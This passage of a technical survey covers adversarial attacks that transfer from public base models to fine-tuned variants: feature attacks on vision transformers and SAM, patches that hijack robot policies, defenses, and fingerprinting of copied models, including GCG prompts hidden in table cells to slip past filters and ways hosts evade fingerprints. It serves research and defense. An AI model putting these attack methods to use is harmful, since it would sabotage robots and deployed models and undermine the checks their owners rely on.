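Zhou and colleagues formally define the problem with the encoder's weights fixed, so the company trains only a classifier on top. This makes the attack much easier. They also tested full fine-tuning as a possible defense, using encoders from one pretraining method, and the attack still worked well. That result is encouraging for an attacker, but the evidence is weak because it covers only one pretraining method.

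The Downstream Transfer Attack of Zheng and colleagues chooses the layer for each image. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. The attack minimizes the average cosine similarity between the clean and altered tokens at layer $k$:

$$\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(h_k(x;\theta_0)_t,\ h_k(x+\delta;\theta_0)_t\big).$$

The method runs three steps on the first layer and stops if the similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise it attacks all layers from a third of the way up, picks the four where the similarity fell most, and attacks them again from the start.

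The table gives the error rates, in percent, that three attacks caused on fully fine-tuned transformers, averaged over ten datasets. NRDM, an older feature attack, targets layer 8 of 12 in every case.

| Pretraining of the base model | PAP | NRDM | Downstream Transfer Attack | Layers easiest to disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (fill in hidden parts of images) | 94.74 | 71.41 | 94.77 | 1–3 |
| DINO (learn from unlabeled images) | 23.02 | 82.47 | 88.13 | 7–9 |
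| AugReg (predict labels) | 34.39 | 93.60 | 96.44 | 11–12 |
| Average | 50.72 | 82.49 | 93.11 | |

The early-layer strategy works very well on the MAE model and poorly on the other two. The transformer in Ban and Dong's experiments was also an MAE model, so their 95.30% result made the strategy look more general than it is. On the AugReg model, attacking the last two layers worked best, even though fine-tuning probably changes them most. Zheng and colleagues found that lower similarity on the base model went with higher success on variants trained on CIFAR-10, whichever layer they attacked. How far the attacker can push a layer's features therefore seems to matter at least as much as how little fine-tuning changes that layer.

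The comparison somewhat favors the newer attack, because it makes a separate perturbation for each image, while PAP uses one for all images. The newer attack is also less effective against some models. On the DINO model fully fine-tuned to read house numbers, it caused errors on 37.09% of images, compared with 78.00% when the fine-tuning used LoRA. Across four datasets, it caused errors on an average of 93.07% of images for variants of a small transformer and 75.25% for variants of a large one.

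The attack also worked on a segmentation model, which labels each pixel rather than the whole image. On this model, fine-tuned from the MAE transformer, the attack cut the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 48.13% to 15.54%. PAP did nearly as well, at 17.45%, which is consistent with the first layer being a good target in MAE models.

### Noise on gradients: attacking copies of SAM

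*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents UMI-GRAT, a feature attack that makes a rough allowance for fine-tuning. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a public model that outlines objects in an image, with a large image encoder and a small decoder that draws the outlines. People who adapt SAM usually fine-tune the encoder and train a new decoder, so UMI-GRAT attacks the encoder's features.

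The attack begins with a universal perturbation, which the attacker prepares in advance on 20,000 ordinary images. Preparation takes seven rounds, each of which updates two copies of the perturbation image by image and then averages them. The attack updates the first copy with five ordinary steps per image, so that it becomes a good starting point for further steps. It makes the smallest change to the second copy that moves each image's features past a set threshold, so that this copy works on most images without further changes. To attack a particular image, the attacker adapts the averaged perturbation to it with one step and improves it with ten more.

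Those ten steps use noisy gradients. Divide the encoder into $m$ modules, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of module $i$'s output with respect to its input. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker follows is

$$v^\top J_mJ_{m-1}\cdots J_1,$$

where $v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final features. Fine-tuning replaces each $J_i$ by $J_i+\Delta J_i$, and the attacker doesn't know $\Delta J_i$. Xia and colleagues substitute Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_i$ multiplied by $J_i$ and, after some simplification, arrive at the quantity that the attack maximizes:

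$$\Big\lVert d_m+\frac1{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,d_i\Big\rVert,\qquad d_i=h_i(x+\delta;\theta_0)-h_i(x;\theta_0).$$

The simplification is loose because the final formula leaves out the later modules, which still act on the noise in terms that appear when the noisy product is multiplied out. The loss is better judged as a heuristic than as a simulation of fine-tuning.

One can see what the heuristic does by averaging over the noise. If the noise draws are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the squared Euclidean length is

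$$\lVert d_m\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\lVert d_i\rVert^2.$$

The noise therefore rewards the attack for disturbing the earlier layers as well as the last one. This could explain why the method works even if the noise doesn't resemble real fine-tuning. Replacing the noise with a fixed bonus for disturbing the earlier layers would test this.

Random weight perturbation changes the network, whereas UMI-GRAT runs the image through the unchanged encoder and uses noise only to alter how much each layer's disturbance contributes to the next step. Unlike the plain gradient noise that failed to help in the LGV experiments, this noise passes back through the network's layers and so affects related pixels together.

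The table compares attacks with a limit of 10/255. Low numbers are good for the attacker in the first and third rows, and high numbers in the second.

| Target | No attack | Basic attack with momentum | Best rival | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans, overlap with correct outline (%) | 81.88 | 40.83 | 25.7 | 5.22 |
| Shadows, error rate | 1.43 | 4.31 | 5.20 | 12.46 |
| Camouflaged objects, structural similarity | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.360 |

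The gains are large for CT scans and shadows, which are unlike SAM's original task. They are small for camouflaged objects in ordinary photos, where even the basic attack worked almost as well on the fine-tuned variant as on SAM itself. On the CT scans, nearly all the improvement came from the noisy gradients, which lowered the overlap to 6.34% on their own. The universal starting point alone lowered it only to 37.54%. This may be partly because Xia and colleagues prepared that starting point on the largest version of SAM, while the CT model was fine-tuned from the smallest.

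The CT model used LoRA and the other two targets used small added modules, so none was fully fine-tuned, although all three had new decoders. The method also did not beat the basic attack on every size of SAM. Its perturbations made on the middle size transferred slightly less well than the basic attack's.

### Patches on robot policies

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, applied the same strategy to robot models. They optimized one visible patch to push the image features as far as possible from their clean values, in both distance and angle. Other terms in the objective draw the model's attention to the patch and pull the patch's features toward phrases such as "pick up" and away from the user's instruction. They also added a faint perturbation that counteracts the patch during optimization, to imitate a surrogate hardened by adversarial training.

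Their theory assumes that a matrix $A$ approximately converts the surrogate's features into the target's. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$, the target's features then move by at least

$$\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert-\varepsilon_E,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon_E$ limits the effect of the part that $A$ doesn't capture. The trouble is that one lost direction is enough to make $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ zero. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and concluded that the models share a low-dimensional subspace. In that case $A$ may shrink the directions outside the subspace to almost nothing, and the bound would promise very little. The argument still gives a reason to aim for shared directions.

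The experiments tested variants of the public robot model OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four groups of tasks. The numbers are the percentages of tasks the robot completed.

| Patch made on | Variant fine-tuned on all four groups | Variants fine-tuned on one group each |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 98.25 | 97.00 |
| A sibling already fine-tuned on one group | 5.75 | 43.50 |
| OpenVLA-7B, the base model | 40.25 | 61.50 |

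The most striking result is a fall in the robot's success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, but the patch appears to come from a sibling model that had trained on some of the target's own tasks. An attacker who has only the base model can lower the rate to 40.25%. That is still a serious loss for the robot's owner, and the best earlier patch lowered the rate only to 65.00%.

The part of the objective that pushes the features away contributes most to the attack. When Lu and colleagues made the patch on the base model without it, the attack weakened, and the separately fine-tuned variants' success rate under attack rose from 61.50% to 85.75%. Removing the attention term, the phrase term or the hardening step raised that rate by 2 points or less. Each average covers 400 trials, so differences that small could be chance.

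In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that any robot model must find its own arm in an image before it can plan a movement, so they attack the features it uses to do this. Their patch suppresses the features of the real arm and takes on arm-like features itself. Across 12 target models, it caused an average failure rate of 63.68%, at least 42 percentage points above earlier patches. A plain picture of a robot arm also did better than several optimized patches, which suggests that transfer depends partly on what the picture shows rather than on quirks of particular weights. However, the average doesn't measure how well the patch survives fine-tuning, because the targets include models with different designs.

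### Why disruption is easier than a chosen output

In most of these experiments, any wrong answer counts as a success. This suits feature attacks, because a disturbance can cause a wrong answer even if it ends up pointing in an unplanned direction. But an attacker who wants a particular answer has to move the features to a particular place.

Suppose an attacker perturbs an image so that its features move a distance of 10, exactly onto the features of a chosen target. Fine-tuning then changes the early layers, and the same perturbation still moves the features by 10, but at 60 degrees to the direction of the target. The features are as far from the clean image's as the attacker intended, but they are still 10 away from the target's, no closer than before the attack. If the classifier has 100 classes and now effectively guesses, it is wrong 99% of the time and gives the attacker's chosen answer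 1% of the time.

Fine-tuning can also change how the later layers map features to answers, which adds a further difficulty. An attacker who doesn't know the classes can still pick an example image $x^*$ and move the input's features toward those of $x^*$ by minimizing $D\big(h_k(x+\delta;\theta_0),h_k(x^*;\theta_0)\big)$. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* aims for a chosen label and *TRAP* for a chosen robot task, so their success rates aren't comparable with those above.

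### Querying the target instead

An attacker who can query the fine-tuned model doesn't need to model its weights. Score-based attacks use changes in the model's output probabilities as the input changes, while decision-based attacks use only its top answer. Xia and colleagues point out that such attacks can take thousands of queries, which makes them slow and easy to notice.

The number of pixels explains the cost. With a random direction $u$ and a small step $s$, two queries give the slope of the attack loss along that direction:

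$$\frac{\ell(x+\delta+su;\theta')-\ell(x+\delta-su;\theta')}{2s}.$$

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$ adjustable values. A gradient estimated from $n$ random directions has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ with the true gradient when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. A thousand directions, which take 2,000 queries, give a cosine similarity of only 0.08.

Using the base model could save many of these queries. If its gradient has a cosine similarity of just 0.1 with the variant's, following it works as well as following an estimate from about 1,500 random directions, and it needs no queries. An attacker can therefore start from an example made on the base model and use queries only to correct it. This saves the most queries when fine-tuning has changed the gradients little, which is also when the attack is most likely to work without any queries.

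### Feature attacks or weight noise?

A feature attack needs the base model's encoder and some images, and it takes little compute. UMI-GRAT takes 0.36 seconds per image once the starting point is ready, compared with 0.32 for the basic attack. The attacker has to choose a layer, but can use the base model to measure how far each layer's features move. Random weight perturbation needs a noise level, which is harder to choose without access to a model similar to the target. However, it works with any attack loss, including one that aims for a specific reply. The Simulated Ensemble Attack used it to make a chatbot produce a chosen phrase, which scrambling features would be very unlikely to do.

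Feature attacks are less effective when fine-tuning rebuilds the features they target or when the attacker picks the wrong layer, and adversarial pretraining weakens them considerably. Adding noise to the weights gives an attack less protection against safety training.

It is hard to say which strategy is stronger, because they have mostly been tested on different kinds of models and with different goals. The main comparisons by Ban and Dong, Zhou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues measure how well attacks disrupt image models, and they don't include random weight perturbation. Tests of random weight perturbation on fine-tuned variants come mainly from vision-language models, where the attack tries to make the model give a chosen reply.

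An attacker doesn't have to choose between them. The noise can go into the weights while the loss measures features:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb E_e\Big[D\big(h_k(x+\delta;\theta_0+e),\,h_k(x;\theta_0+e)\big)\Big].$$

Here only noise in the first $k$ layers affects an attack on layer $k$, so attacking the first layer leaves almost no changes to simulate. Noise can help more when the best layer to disturb is deep in the network, as in the DINO and AugReg models, because fine-tuning can change many of the layers leading to it.

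## What can model owners do about such attacks, and with them?

A company that fine-tunes a public model can try to defend its version against attacks built on the original. The public model's developer may instead want such attacks to survive fine-tuning, because an input that works on both models can show that one was copied from the other.

### Fine-tuning against attacks on the original

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first tried the easy defenses in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. Several of these researchers had built AdvEncoder, one of the feature attacks on image encoders. The team attacked traffic-sign classifiers with AdvEncoder and PAP, and counted an attack as successful whenever it changed the predicted label.

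None of 19 ways of distorting the image before classifying it, even at full strength, brought AdvEncoder's success rate below 40%. Pruning weakened the attacks only slightly until it had removed 60% of the weights, by which point accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%. When only the new output layer was adversarially trained, the attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average, because the attacker had the exact weights of every other layer.

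Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first trains the whole model adversarially on the company's images. The encoder's learning rate is 50 times lower than the new output layer's, so that the encoder keeps what it learned in pretraining. Raising the encoder's rate 100-fold cut accuracy on one task from 77.84% to 24.51%. A penalty also keeps the distances between the altered images' features close to the distances between the original images' features.

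The second stage tries to recover accuracy on ordinary images. For each layer $i$, it estimates

$$\max_{\lVert e_i\rVert\le\gamma\lVert\theta_i\rVert}L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta+e_i)-L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images, $e_i$ changes only that layer's weights, and $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. This is the sharpness that SAM tries to reduce, measured one layer at a time. Gen-AF then trains the least sensitive 20% of layers on unaltered images and freezes the rest.

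The table averages the results over ten encoders pretrained on ImageNet. It shows accuracy in percent, with a perturbation limit of 10/255.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean images | Gen-AF, clean images | Gen-AF, AdvEncoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 63.0 | 89.4 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| Traffic signs | 89.1 | 99.6 | 95.3 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 71.9 | 79.2 | 71.1 |
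| STL10 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| House numbers | 71.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 |

The attack lowered the accuracy of the Gen-AF models by about 10 points on average. Without the defense, it changed the label on about 70% of images.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so the 26-point gain on animals probably means that the ordinary fine-tuning was weak. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reached about 93% on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and Gen-AF lowered this to 85% and 86%. A drop of about 7 points is probably closer to what a company with a well-trained model should expect.

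The averages also hide some failures. PAP reduced one Gen-AF model's accuracy on the 20 ImageNet classes from 84.40% to 14.20%.

Zhou and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defense. In their published algorithm, Gen-AF makes the altered training images once, before training starts, so the model trains on attacks against its starting weights. An attacker who knew this could run Gen-AF on the same public encoder with other data, then attack the resulting model. This would probably remove some of the protection, but how much is unknown.

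Another training defense relies on a fixed pattern that the attacker doesn't know. In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to guess randomly on ordinary images and to answer correctly when the pattern is added. The owner then adds the pattern to every incoming image. This is meant to make the model's loss rise steeply in a different direction from the surrogate's. They designed the defense for transfer between models in general, where the surrogate usually has a different architecture, so it may work less well against an attacker who has the target's own base model.

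### Starting from a hardened base model

A company could also choose a base model whose developer has already trained it adversarially. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out when this robustness carries over. Let $h(x)$ be the features that reach the output layer, $s_j$ the score for class $j$ and $w_j$ the weights that produce it. A classifier that chooses class $y$ keeps its answer if

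$$\lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert\le\min_{j\ne y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert}.$$

If the chosen class scores 6 higher than the only other class, and the two classes' weight vectors differ by a vector of length 3, the attacker has to move the features by more than 2 to change the answer. When a company trains only the output layer, how far a given attack moves the features depends only on the base model, so the base model's developer can measure it once for all such variants.

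The condition is stricter than necessary. In one test, it guaranteed the answer on 13.4% of images, while 42.2% withstood the actual attack.

Full fine-tuning changes the features, so the guarantee measured on the base model no longer applies. Nern and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on two adversarially trained base models. Each cell shows percent accuracy on clean images, then on attacked ones.

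| Base model's training data | New task | Output layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photos of scenery | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Photos of scenery | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |
| ImageNet | Pictures of clothing | 87.2 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |

Full fine-tuning destroyed most of the robustness inherited from the CIFAR-100 model, but with the ImageNet model it kept at least as much robustness as training only the output layer did. The difference may come from how well the base model's robustness extends to the new images. An attack moved the ImageNet model's features by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet pictures, 2.75 on scenery, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on clothing. A company can measure this shift on unlabeled images before training. Training only the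 output layer seems likely to keep the robustness if the shift is small, but not if it is large.

These attacks used the finished classifier's own weights, so the attacker knew more than a grey-box attacker would. Attacks made on the base model should do less damage. But a hardened public model may also be a better surrogate, especially against hardened targets, as Awad and colleagues found.

### Checking the camera against the robot's joints

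A robot's joint sensors tell its owner where the arm really is, and an image can't alter that information. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that patches which transfer between robot tasks tend to distort how the model sees the robot itself. Some patches hide the arm, and others look like a second arm.

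The defense combines these readings with the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. It then checks which parts of the picture have features typical of the robot rather than the background. If those parts are too far from the expected place, it raises an alarm, finds the regions that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the vision encoder from using them. The model needs no retraining.

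Wang and colleagues tested patches from earlier studies, including those of Lu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues. OpenVLA completed at most 10% of its simulated tasks under any of these patches. With the defense, it completed between 42% and 75%, close to its normal 53% to 78%. On tasks without a patch, the defense changed the success rate by at most 3 percentage points. A real robot arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defense.

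Unlike Gen-AF, this defense was tested against attackers who knew about it. One version of the attack was designed to leave the robot's features unchanged, and another included the detector's mismatch score in its objective. Each was either caught or about as harmless as a patch of random noise.

This is encouraging, but both versions adapted the same existing attack, and Wang and colleagues ran them on only one model and one group of tasks. They also acknowledge that a patch could change how the model represents an object without affecting how it represents the arm. Such a patch would probably transfer less well between tasks, but an attacker who wants to disrupt one task may not need it to transfer.

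### Why secrecy is weak, and what to test

A company can make an attack harder by keeping its base model secret, but its model's answers can reveal which one it was. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, developed LLMPrint, a method for tracing language models to their base. It needs the weights of the candidate base model, but only text answers from the suspect model. They tested it on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized variants of five base models (quantizing stores the weights less precisely), and report high detection rates with almost no false alarms.

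They intended the method for developers, but an attacker could use it too. Even without queries, an attacker can guess that a product comes from one of a few popular public models and prepare an input for each. A company should therefore assume that the attacker knows the base model, and measure what that knowledge is worth before release:

1. Make adversarial inputs on the base model, using an ordinary attack, one with weight noise, one on internal features and one on copies fine-tuned with unrelated data.
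2. Run them on both the base model and the variant, along with the unaltered inputs and some adversarial inputs made on an unrelated model.
3. Attack the variant directly, to see how much worse things would be if its weights leaked.
4. If the variant has a defense, apply the same defense to another copy of the base model and attack that copy too.

Suppose adversarial inputs made with the base model succeed 60% of the time on that model and 25% of the time on the variant. Suppose also that, on the variant, unaltered inputs produce the same bad result 5% of the time and adversarial inputs made with an unrelated model produce it 8% of the time. The attack then adds 20 percentage points to the variant's failure rate, and about 17 of them come from the shared base model.

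A company testing its own model can reasonably choose the attacks' settings by looking at the variant's results, since this errs on the side of caution. It should also use enough inputs. If an attack fails on every one of 300 inputs, the company can be 95% confident that its true success rate on similar inputs is below 1%, but a better attack could still succeed. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model.

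### Examples that only copies inherit

The developer of a base model can use adversarial examples that survive fine-tuning as evidence that another model was derived from it. Suppose someone sells a model and denies that it is a derivative. If the developer has an input that makes every derivative, and no unrelated model, give an odd answer the developer chose, one query could settle the dispute. An ordinary transferable example isn't enough, because it may fool unrelated models too.

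Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, built image inputs for this purpose. They prepared two groups of classifiers. The derived ones learned from the original model's answers, and the independent ones learned from the true labels. If $T_D(x)$ is the share of derived models that give the chosen label to input $x$ and $T_I(x)$ is the share of independent models that do, the score is

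$$\mathrm{Confer}(x)=T_D(x)\,\big(1-T_I(x)\big).$$

An input that fools 90% of derived models and 20% of independent ones scores $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. An input that fools every model scores 0, as does one that fools only the original. These shares of fooled models change in jumps, so the method replaces them with the models' average predicted probabilities, which lets it raise the score by gradient steps.

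To test a suspect model, the developer counts how often it agrees with the original on a set of these inputs. Lukas and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for earlier fingerprints. The AUC is the probability that a random copy scores higher than a random unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The fingerprint survived distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the old one. It also survived transfer learning, as long as whoever copied the model didn't have the developer's dataset.

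This method extends an ordinary ensemble attack by adding independent models that the input should not fool. An attacker has no reason to avoid fooling unrelated models, but the developer needs an input that exploits something only the model family shares.

### Fingerprints for language models

*SRAF* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) optimizes prompts that make Llama-2-7B and its derivatives give a predefined answer. It uses GCG to raise the answer's average log-probability across several related models and several chat templates (the standard text that an application wraps around a user's message). It places the optimized tokens in the cells of a table, where a filter is less likely to flag nonsense. It doesn't train against unrelated models and only checks afterwards that they don't give the predefined answer.

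The table shows how often the prompts produced the chosen answer, in percent. The last column is for prompts optimized on the base model and a pruned version of it, with two chat templates.

| Model tested | Base model only | Base, pruned copy and two templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | 78 | 98 |
| After preference optimization (DPO) | 34 | 82 |
| Vicuna, a chat variant | 14 | 56 |
| Chinese-language variant | 8 | 60 |
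| Finance variant | 2 | 16 |
| Code variant | 0 | 12 |
| Llemma, a mathematics variant | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated models, average | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated models, highest | 2 | 8 |

The combination greatly improves survival but also makes false matches more common. Llemma, a real derivative, gives the chosen answer less often than the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. With 50 prompts, the expected number of matches is about 28 for Vicuna and 4 for Qwen, which are easy to tell apart, but only 2 for Llemma.

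The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues chose this combination by comparing many on these same variants. They did find the same overall benefit in two other model families, Qwen2.5 and Ministral.

Two of their findings also matter for attacks. Adding chat templates alone helped about as much as adding one related model, so varying the input can apparently replace some of the variety in the weights. Also, the model closest to the base was not the most useful one to add. WizardMath's weights are nearly identical to those of Llama-2, but prompts optimized on both worked on fewer than 10% of attempts across the supervised variants, compared with about 22% for prompts optimized on Llama-2 and its much less similar pruned copy. This fits the results on ensembles for image jailbreaks.

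LLMPrint takes a different approach and doesn't require any single prompt to be reliable. Each of its prompts makes the base model slightly prefer one random token over another as the first word of its answer. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the two tokens and $m=z^+-z^-$, the main part of its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,\lvert m\rvert,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term rewards a preference for the chosen token, and the second keeps that preference small. For $\alpha$ below one half, the minimum is at $m=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.25$, the chosen token is therefore three times as likely as the other. A further term keeps all the remaining tokens unlikely, so that fine-tuning doesn't easily bring in a third candidate.

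Attackers want a wide margin, since inputs that succeed by a wide margin tend to survive better, but Hu and colleagues want a narrow one because a preference close to the decision boundary is more specific to one model. The developer's test can still work if fine-tuning changes some of the preferences. Suppose there are 100 prompts. An unrelated model would agree on about 50 by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. A derivative that keeps 80 of the preferences is six standard deviations above that, even though fine-tuning has changed the other 20. An attacker with a single image to upload can't combine weak evidence from many prompts as the developer does.

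LLMPrint missed some derivatives, mostly ones that had become much worse at general benchmarks. Hu and colleagues see this as a weakness of those models rather than of the fingerprint. That is a little generous to LLMPrint, because a badly damaged model is still a derivative, though few people would want to steal one.

### When the copier fights back

Most of these tests use models that people had modified for ordinary reasons, such as improving their mathematics or reducing their size. A copy is harder to identify when someone is deliberately hiding it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (September 2025) studied a host who controls the copied model and expects the developer to test it. They designed evasion methods that targeted the weaknesses of ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated them all, while keeping the models useful to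 ordinary users.

The host has an advantage because every query passes through its system, where it can change the model's inputs and outputs. A developer who can inspect the suspect weights doesn't face this problem and could use a certified watermark, but only if the watermark was in the model before release.

An honest company might weaken a fingerprint by accident. Zhou and colleagues found that Gen-AF also disrupted backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the base model. It reduced one trigger's success rate from 98.64% to 3.24% and another's from 99.14% to 30.74%. They did not test fingerprints, but training that removes inherited weaknesses could plausibly remove a fingerprint too.

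A failed match does not prove that a model is independent. Many matches are still good evidence of copying when unrelated models rarely answer the prompts in the same way, especially if the developer recorded the prompts before seeing the suspect model.
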